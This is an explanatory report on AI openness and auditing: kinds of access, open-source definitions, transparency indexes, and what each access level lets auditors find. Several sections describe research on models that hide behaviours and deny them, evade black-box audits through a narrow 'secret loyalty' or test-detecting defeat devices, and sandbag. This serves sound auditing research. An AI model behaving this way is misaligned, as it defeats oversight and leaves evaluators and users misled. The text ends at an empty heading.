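# Transparency of AI systems as a basis for audits, reproducibility and vulnerability disclosure

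## What can be open about an AI system?

The core of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, is a model, which consists of a large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers arrive at the numbers by training, an automatic process that adjusts them gradually using a large number of examples. They usually add other software to the model, such as standing instructions and filters, before offering it to the public. A developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately. Most publish only some of them, and what they withhold limits what outsiders can check.

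Outsiders check AI systems in several ways. An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors had not yet agreed on common norms, so the word "audit" covers anything from a few days of questioning a chatbot to a long inspection of company records. In a reproduction, someone else repeats a published test to see whether they get the same result. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a fault privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed time.

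Faults in AI systems go by several names. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), which proposes a common reporting form for AI developers and security bodies, uses "flaw" as the widest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system. A flaw need not involve malice or have harmed anyone yet. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a vulnerability in exactly the same words; safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". Suppose a certain phrase makes a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. This is a flaw from the day the shop switches the chatbot on, and a security researcher would call it a vulnerability.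 It leads to an incident once a stranger uses the phrase and obtains an address.

### The parts and what they show

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | How the model behaves on any input, and what it could do after further training |
| Running code | The program that applies the weights to an input, including the model's architecture | Together with the weights, how to run the model on one's own machines |
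| Training code | The programs that prepared the data and adjusted the weights | How the developer built the model, and which choices may have caused a fault |
| Training data | The text, images or other examples used in training | What the model could have learned or memorised, and whether test questions were among it |
| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of each user's message | What the operator told the model to do, as distinct from what training taught it |
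| Filters | Separate programs that block or change inputs and outputs | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a screen around it |
| Documentation | The developer's account of the system, its uses and its limits | What the developer claims, and so what an auditor can hold it to |
| Internal test results | The developer's own evaluations | What the developer knew before release, and where to look next |

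The system prompt and filters are easy to overlook because users of the finished product never see them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list other things that can stand between the user and the language model in a commercial product: web search, stored details about the user, connections to other programs, and hidden reasoning steps. A chatbot may be good at sums because it uses a calculator. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a separate rule, the decoding strategy, picks one. Providers generally do not reveal which rule they use.

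To explain a result, a tester needs to know which part of the system produced it. If a chatbot declines to discuss a medicine, the refusal may come from the model's training, from a sentence in the system prompt or from a filter that reacted to one word. Each cause needs a different remedy, but they can all look the same from the outside. Michaelov and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of closed chat products use a hidden system prompt. Anthropic's Claude was one of the few products whose developer had published any part of the prompt.

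### Why weights are not source code

Much of the vocabulary of openness comes from software, where it refers to source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into instructions it can execute. People can read source code, so if a lending program turns down every applicant from one district, a reviewer can find the line containing that rule and delete it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about its AI definition uses the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as the standard case. Humans programmed the kernel, other developers can study and change the source, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it.

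If a trained model rejects certain applicants, no single line in its weights states the rule. The cause is spread across a great many numbers that nobody chose individually, and the file contains only those numbers. People who have the weights can run the model on any input, as often as their computing resources allow, and record every intermediate value. They can also alter the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples. But they cannot tell what the model will do by reading the file. Interpretability research, which tries to work out the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, recovers some of this information by experiment, though it does not produce a readable program.

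A reviewer can learn a good deal about ordinary software by reading its code, but someone examining a model mostly has to run experiments on it. Developers also cannot remove a bad behaviour from a model by correcting a faulty line of code, so they must train the model further or add safeguards around it.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues describe four kinds of access an auditor may be given: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box". They took the first three terms from security and software testing and added the fourth themselves.

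- **Black-box access** lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Anyone with a chatbot account has this much.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside. The auditor might see the probabilities the model gave to the words it could have produced, or some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. There are many shades of grey.
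- **White-box access** is full access to the system: the weights, all activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in each number would change the result) and the ability to fine-tune.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal evaluations.

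Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, a form of grey-box access that lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy the weights.

Black-, grey- and white-box access describe how far an auditor can see into the model, while outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have a company's complete training records without being able to query the model, or have the weights and know nothing about the data. The amount of outside-the-box access also varies greatly. As Casper and colleagues point out, a model card, the short summary that many developers publish with a release, is much less informative than comprehensive records of training and testing. Each kind of access permits tests that the others do not, so "an independent auditor examined the model" means little unless readers know what access the auditor had.

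### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A developer can grant access to one auditor under contract, or to everybody by publishing. The second choice gives the usual classes of model.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's product or programming interface. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Claude and GPT as the obvious examples. The public gets black-box access to such a model, and sometimes limited grey-box access.

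With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the architecture and the code needed to run it. Lambert's examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Anyone with enough computing power has white-box access, and the developer can't change a copy that has already been downloaded. But the training data may remain secret, and an auditor's copy lacks any filters and instructions the developer adds to the model in its own products.

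Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about four months. Outsiders can therefore examine the weights of models about three to six months behind the frontier, but not those of the frontier models themselves.

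A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Lambert's examples are EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. Mozilla adds a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released in full. Such a release provides much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, but it may not include internal test results or details of the model's deployment. Some releases fall between open weights and full openness. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

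### The dispute over "open source AI"

Many developers call an open-weight model "open source", and a good deal of argument has followed from that. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published an *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without modifications. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply:

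- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item is a compromise. The developer must describe all the data, list what is publicly available and say where to obtain the rest, even if for a fee. According to the Initiative's FAQ, developers must share any data they legally can, but they can keep data such as medical records private if they describe it in detail. The definition also applies to individual components, so a company that uses the term "open source weights" must release the code and the data information behind them.

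Most well-known releases do not meet this definition. When volunteers tried it out in 2024, Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. Two years later, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required description of the data.

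The Open Source Initiative objects to companies taking credit for openness when they release only a model's weights. In an explainer, it argues that without the training code and data, nobody else can replicate the model's development or find out where a bias came in. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that some supposedly open models limit commercial use or the number of users. The Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, considers openness a threshold that a system either meets or does not, and rejects the view, held by Lambert among others, that it is a spectrum.

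Others think the threshold is too low. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) called the new definition terrible. He argued that training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. He suspected that industry had captured the Initiative, and suggested calling the partly open cases "open weights". Maffulli replied in the comments that Meta had not written the definition and was vehemently opposing it, and that developers have to release all the data they legally can. Almost a year later, FOSS Force (2025) went back to two of the first critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition for software, and neither had changed their mind.

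The disagreement is over whether training data is equivalent to source code, and the Initiative says it is not. People who want to change a trained model usually fine-tune its weights rather than retrain it from the data. Even the original developers find it hard to repeat a training run reliably. Requiring all the data to be shared would also limit open source AI to systems built from freely shareable material, which the Initiative expects would be a tiny niche.

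A detailed description of the training data seems to be enough for modifying a model, but much less adequate for checking one. An auditor who wants to know whether the training set contained private records or benchmark questions needs to search it, since relying on a description means trusting the developer. For an audit, the list of what the developer released matters more than whether the system is labelled "open".

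### How much developers disclose

The fullest measurement of this openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have run since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that many products are built on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, computing power, code), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and consequences. A company earns points, for example, for disclosing the size of its training data, keeping a public log of changes to the model, and stating how outsiders can report flaws.

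Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, which raised the final scores by almost ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the process. It also measures only disclosure, so a company with a bad model could still score well.

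IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was 40.69, which the published summaries round to 40 or 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

The drop in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish the code and the prompts.

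The 2025 index also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored low. Without them, the average would be about 49. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, companies had used those reports to disclose a good deal of information that was not public before.

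Some of the decline is nonetheless real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5. However, IBM and the business software company Writer raised their scores considerably on the harder test. It seems that several large developers disclose less than they did, and that the drop of 17 or 18 points does not measure how much less. No newer edition has replaced these numbers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, still relied on them and gave the same warning about the changed criteria.

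Companies were most secretive about what goes into their models. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points in that group, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Only IBM described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and only IBM gave outside parties such as auditors access to the data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

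The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. Most of that advantage comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the average for all thirteen companies. Anyone can download and experiment on these three companies' weights, but the companies disclose little about how they made them.

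## What can an auditor establish with each kind of access?

Casper and colleagues tabulated the techniques that each of the four kinds of access permits. An auditor with grey-box access can do everything that black-box access allows, and one with white-box access can do all of that and more. Outside-the-box access permits a separate set of studies of the data, code and records behind the model.

### Test sets and manual probing

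The basic black-box technique is the test set, a fixed list of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. An auditor of a lending model might submit a thousand invented applications and compare the approval rates for men and women. This measures the model's approval rates on applications of that kind. Since the list is fixed, the auditor can reuse it on next year's version or on a competitor's model.

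In manual probing, testers try to make the system fail and adapt their questions to its answers. Software can do much of this by generating many variations on a question and keeping those that come closest to causing a failure. Testers can also look for attacks that work on an open-weight model and try them on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. A successful attack proves that the failure exists, and the developer can check the transcript. If testers find no failure, that is much weaker evidence, because it depends on their skill and the time they had.

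### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 independent queries and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same figure. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but this test can't show it. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean queries.

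The calculation also treats the test queries as random draws from the same pool as real use. If all 3,000 were polite questions in English, the bound doesn't cover questions in Bengali or attempts to break the system, and sending more polite English questions won't help. The calculation assumes the queries are independent, too. If an auditor rewords each of thirty questions a hundred times, the resulting 3,000 queries cover only thirty topics.

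Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that fail almost only on prompts outside the pool auditors usually test. They trained three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

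Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questioning, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. Every attempt failed when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden loyalty, and also when the auditor knew which views triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one of the models. The samples are small and nobody tried white-box methods on the models, but a model could clearly fail 70% of the time on the right inputs and still show no failures on other inputs.

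### How a black-box test can mislead

An auditor's choice of inputs can hide a problem even in a large test. For example, a model for ranking job applicants might ignore the applicant's sex but mark down graduates of women's colleges. An auditor who submits pairs of applications that differ only in the stated sex would find no difference in ranking. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

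Filters cause a different mistake. If a filter blocks a chatbot's answers to a hundred questions about making a poison, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know how to make one. Anyone who gets past the filter could still obtain that knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend two remedies that don't require access to the model's internals. The developer can switch the filters off for the auditor or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Seeing the system prompt also helps the auditor.

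A developer can also tune a system to perform better during tests than in normal use. The standard example is Volkswagen, which, as *AI Deception* (2023) recounts, programmed its diesel engines to pollute less only during emissions tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the milder example of smartphones with software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. In an episode of *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute for AI auditing, discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception.

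Regulators call Volkswagen's software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that detect when they are being tested, covertly change their behaviour in response, and therefore perform differently in tests than in use. It also argues that a defeat device can emerge from training without anyone designing it. If so, an auditor can't rule one out by establishing that the developer is honest.

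A model provider can cheat on a fairness audit by changing only a few answers. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from a majority group and 40% from a minority group, and the audit allows a gap of ten percentage points. The auditor submits 900 majority and 100 minority applications. The lender can pass by changing ten minority refusals to approvals, which is 1% of all answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of changes needed grows with the amount of unfairness to hide and with the size of the smallest group, so an unbalanced test set makes cheating easier.

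One defence is to include questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from decisions that real customers received. With 50 such questions scattered at random through the test above, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 questions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has no outside knowledge and sees only a single audit interface can't detect the manipulation if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. Passing the audit then shows that the interface meets the threshold, but not whether the product does.

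Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) mentions a method of hiding the audit questions inside a larger set, and an auditor could also open ordinary customer accounts. But ordinary customers can't have the filters switched off, so an auditor who wants to test the system without them needs help from the developer, who will then know who the auditor is.

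### Output probabilities

With grey-box access, an auditor may be able to see the probabilities that a language model gives to the possible next pieces of text. The auditor can use these to work out how likely a bad answer was, even if the model didn't give it. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer one time in 10,000, an auditor who asks the question twenty times will almost certainly miss it. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate that rate from a single run by multiplying together the ones for each piece of the answer.

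Small probabilities matter because they accumulate. If question i produces a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure over n questions is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 10,000 questions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failure, that is 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures that no test had yet produced. They generated many questions meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured each one's probability of success. Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the top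 ten scores and extended it to much larger numbers of questions.

When the risk over 90,000 questions was forecast from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This method gives an auditor an estimate of the actual risk, while the sampling bound gives only an upper limit. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecast relies on a line fitted through ten points, which depends a good deal on which questions happened to be in the test. The method also assumes that the later questions are of the same kind as the first 900.

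### Gradient-guided search and changes to activations

Gradients show how a small change to any number in a model's calculation would affect the result, and developers use them to adjust the weights in training. An auditor with white-box access can use them to adjust the input instead. For a model that classifies images, the gradient shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would bring the model closer to a mistake, so a program can change every pixel slightly in the right direction and repeat. An auditor with only black-box access has to find the direction by trial and error, which takes many more queries.

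Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Researchers have several approximate methods, which often find inputs that look like gibberish. Human testers would hardly ever think of these inputs, so Casper and colleagues regard gradient-guided and manual searches as complementary. A thorough gradient-guided search that finds nothing is better evidence of the system's worst-case behaviour than an unsuccessful manual search, although it can still miss things.

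The auditor can also change the activations directly while the model is running, instead of searching for an input that changes them. A secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour may be almost impossible to guess, but it works by changing the activations, and the auditor may be able to find a similar change without knowing the phrase. A model that keeps behaving well under a wide range of such changes is likely to resist many untested inputs. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no real input that would produce the activations that caused it. Casper and colleagues described this method in 2024 as an area of active research, and the studies they cite to link robustness to activation changes with robustness to inputs concern vision models.

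### Interpretability

Interpretability research can provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular problem, which is very hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor might worry that a chatbot answers differently depending on whether users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare examples of its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, in which case it can't be adjusting its answers to suit them.

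This reasoning can fail because the information might be there in a form that the classifier can't read. A classifier's success is also inconclusive, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that contributed to the paper by Casper and colleagues, argues that good behaviour is more reassuring when the auditor also understands what produced it. That seems correct, but the tools for finding the causes of behaviour are immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where one team hid models' abilities and another tried to detect this, the researchers explored several promising internal methods only after the blind test had ended.

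Interpretability also helps auditors explain decisions and helps developers repair faults. When a language model is asked to explain a decision, its justification tends not to match how it reached the decision, so an auditor who has to explain a refused loan needs another source for the explanation. Black-box testing mostly yields more examples of a failure to train on, and that training may remove the symptom without the cause. An auditor who can trace the fault to a particular part of the model gives the developer something more precise to fix.

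### Fine-tuning to reveal dormant abilities

Language models learn some dangerous things from internet text. Developers then train them to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge may remain. To find out, an auditor can fine-tune the model on a few examples in which it complies, then test it again. If the model can now answer questions that the examples didn't cover, it must already have had the ability. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models.

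Fine-tuning gives an auditor a better estimate of the most a model could do for someone who misuses it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, and for closed models whose developers sell a fine-tuning service. It also matters for any model that someone might steal. If an ability doesn't appear after fine-tuning, that is some evidence that the model lacks it, though a person with more data or more patience might still bring it out.

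### Data, code and internal findings

The techniques so far all examine the model, but some questions concern how the developer made it. A search of the training data can find private records, test questions and harmful material. Casper and colleagues describe studies of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that had previously gone unnoticed.

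Data access also worked in the secret loyalty experiment. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each training set and had a language model rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. In the set where one in eight conversations was meant to instil the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were of that kind. In the set where the share was one in 32, one of the three with the top rating was. Without the politician's name, none of the five black-box techniques had found anything in the models trained on these sets. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

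Data alone won't show how a model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the design and on settings chosen during training. They say the training procedure alone isn't enough either, but it can reveal decisions that are hard to infer from outputs. For example, around 2017, a formula in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider testing the feed might have noticed a lot of angry posts, and reading the formula would have shown them a likely cause.

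Company records also show what the developer knew. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who report only the results of tests run with safeguards in place, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. An auditor with the full internal reports can spot this and avoid repeating tests the company has already done well.

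Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole company, because some risks lie in how it protects the model weights from theft or in systems that only its own staff use. The public can't query those internal systems, and querying a chatbot won't show who has the password to the server that stores the weights.

### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur make the fullest case for black-box testing, which they treat as the minimum every auditor should have, while accepting that some audits need more. They argue mainly that it produces evidence about the particular system under examination, whereas data, code and design documents are each compatible with many different systems. They compare it to crash-testing a car. Access to the weights would also let the auditor inspect every component, but the crash is better evidence of what happens to the people in the car. Similarly,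 testing a finished chatbot covers the system prompt, the filters and everything else users encounter, which testing the weights alone leaves out.

Black-box tests are also easy to repeat. The same test works on models with different designs, so an auditor doesn't need a new one whenever a developer changes the architecture. Auditing people is far harder. To test a company's recruiters for discrimination in this way, an auditor would have to sit them all down with a pile of applications, and they could easily hide their real preferences. A black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor gets the same system as everybody else, so Cen and Alur go too far in believing that the guarantee always holds.

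Security is another argument for black-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. An auditor who sees activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Notes on how to defeat a filter, or the data used to bring back a dangerous ability, would help criminals if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, but black-box access largely avoids them.

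Some experimental evidence also supports black-box audits. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies, for example, a factor known to increase risk appeared to reduce it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, using only queries. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes, and almost always listed it first among the problems it reported.

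The auditor raised many other problems, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described things that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A simple program written for the task found all 24 flaws. Conditions also favoured the auditor, because each model took only 25 inputs, the flaws were large, and the instructions named the kinds of problem to look for. A chatbot accepts any text, and its auditor may not know what to look for. Seeing the weights hardly improved the auditor's description of two neural networks, but neither had planted flaws, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find them.

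In its 2021 comments on the European Union's proposed AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and cite it as a case of industry lobbying to limit auditors' access. They reply that white-box methods find more problems even in a system that the public will only use as a black box.

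An auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, so there is no need to choose between them. Google had a narrow point about source code, since the code used to train a model doesn't show how the model behaves, but that is only a reason not to rely on code alone. Google's claim was also about performance, while auditors often want code and records to establish causes and responsibility, such as why Facebook's feed favoured angry posts.

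Draft EU rules would let the European Commission's evaluators see the weights of general-purpose models and the infrastructure that hosts them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, supports this access. In 2026, the software trade association BSA objected that the draft extends to every level of access that a company's employees have, and doesn't require evaluators to show that they need it for their stated purpose. Brundage and colleagues would also match access to the purpose of the audit, as well as to how much assurance people want from it. The highest of their four levels of assurance would rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

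## Do auditors who have the weights find more?

Researchers test this with auditing games. One team trains a fault into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often each kind of access leads to success. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so this result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

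### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

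Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

The investigator is also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and add to its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. It makes ten guesses at the end, and the run succeeds if any is right. This standard is generous, since an auditor who gave a company a list of ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would not prove much. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

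| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated black-box auditor | 30.9% |
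| Steering the target's activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target out of its usual assistant role, in which it was trained not to confess. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. When the investigator had the target write the user's side of the conversation, the model that was biased towards Anthropic staff invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator checked how the model treated people from different companies. On the two versions of this model with the weaker training against confessing, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

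Two of the five white-box tools steer the model by changing its activations, and the other three translate activations into words or themes. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on those that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. The tools lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the stronger training. The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out over all 56 models.

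The black-box tools' lead also depends on the group. Raw text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues raw text, so planting the behaviour through documents favours this tool. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

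### Why useful evidence was often wasted

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, the investigator often didn't use its tool, or used it badly. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway. The same tools worked much better with a helper model because the helper supplied the variety that the investigator didn't.

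Second, a noisy tool can draw the investigator away from better methods. When the investigator steered the target towards honesty, the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and it missed some behaviours that ordinary questioning would have found.

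Third, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known fault than to work out the fault from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A white-box tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator could misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries of another model described its enthusiasm rising during a conversation, but the investigator took this for sycophancy.

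The gap may be due more to the investigator than to the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help. Nobody has published the same comparison with one of the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the "black-box" tools require

The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they reveal nothing about the model's internals, but they need more access than an ordinary chat product offers. The benchmark therefore does not show that auditors can do without the weights. Raw text completion requires the provider to accept text without the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Auditors also need control over those markers to have the target model write the user's messages. To write the start of the model's reply themselves, they need an interface that accepts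 a partly written answer.

Closed providers differ in which of these tools they allow, and they change their rules. OpenAI sold raw text completion with GPT-3 but not with GPT-4. Anthropic's programming interface let customers write the start of a reply for earlier Claude models, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders who examine frontier systems often get access only to the programming interface, at the developer's discretion. Anyone who has the weights can use all three tools without anyone's permission.

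AuditBench also tested only a small part of what white-box access allows. The three tools that translate activations gave the investigator a fixed report on 50 prepared prompts, so it couldn't choose the inputs. The investigator also couldn't retrain the target. Since it had only one extra tool at a time, the benchmark measures what each tool adds to chat, but not what the tools achieve together.

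### The sandbagging games

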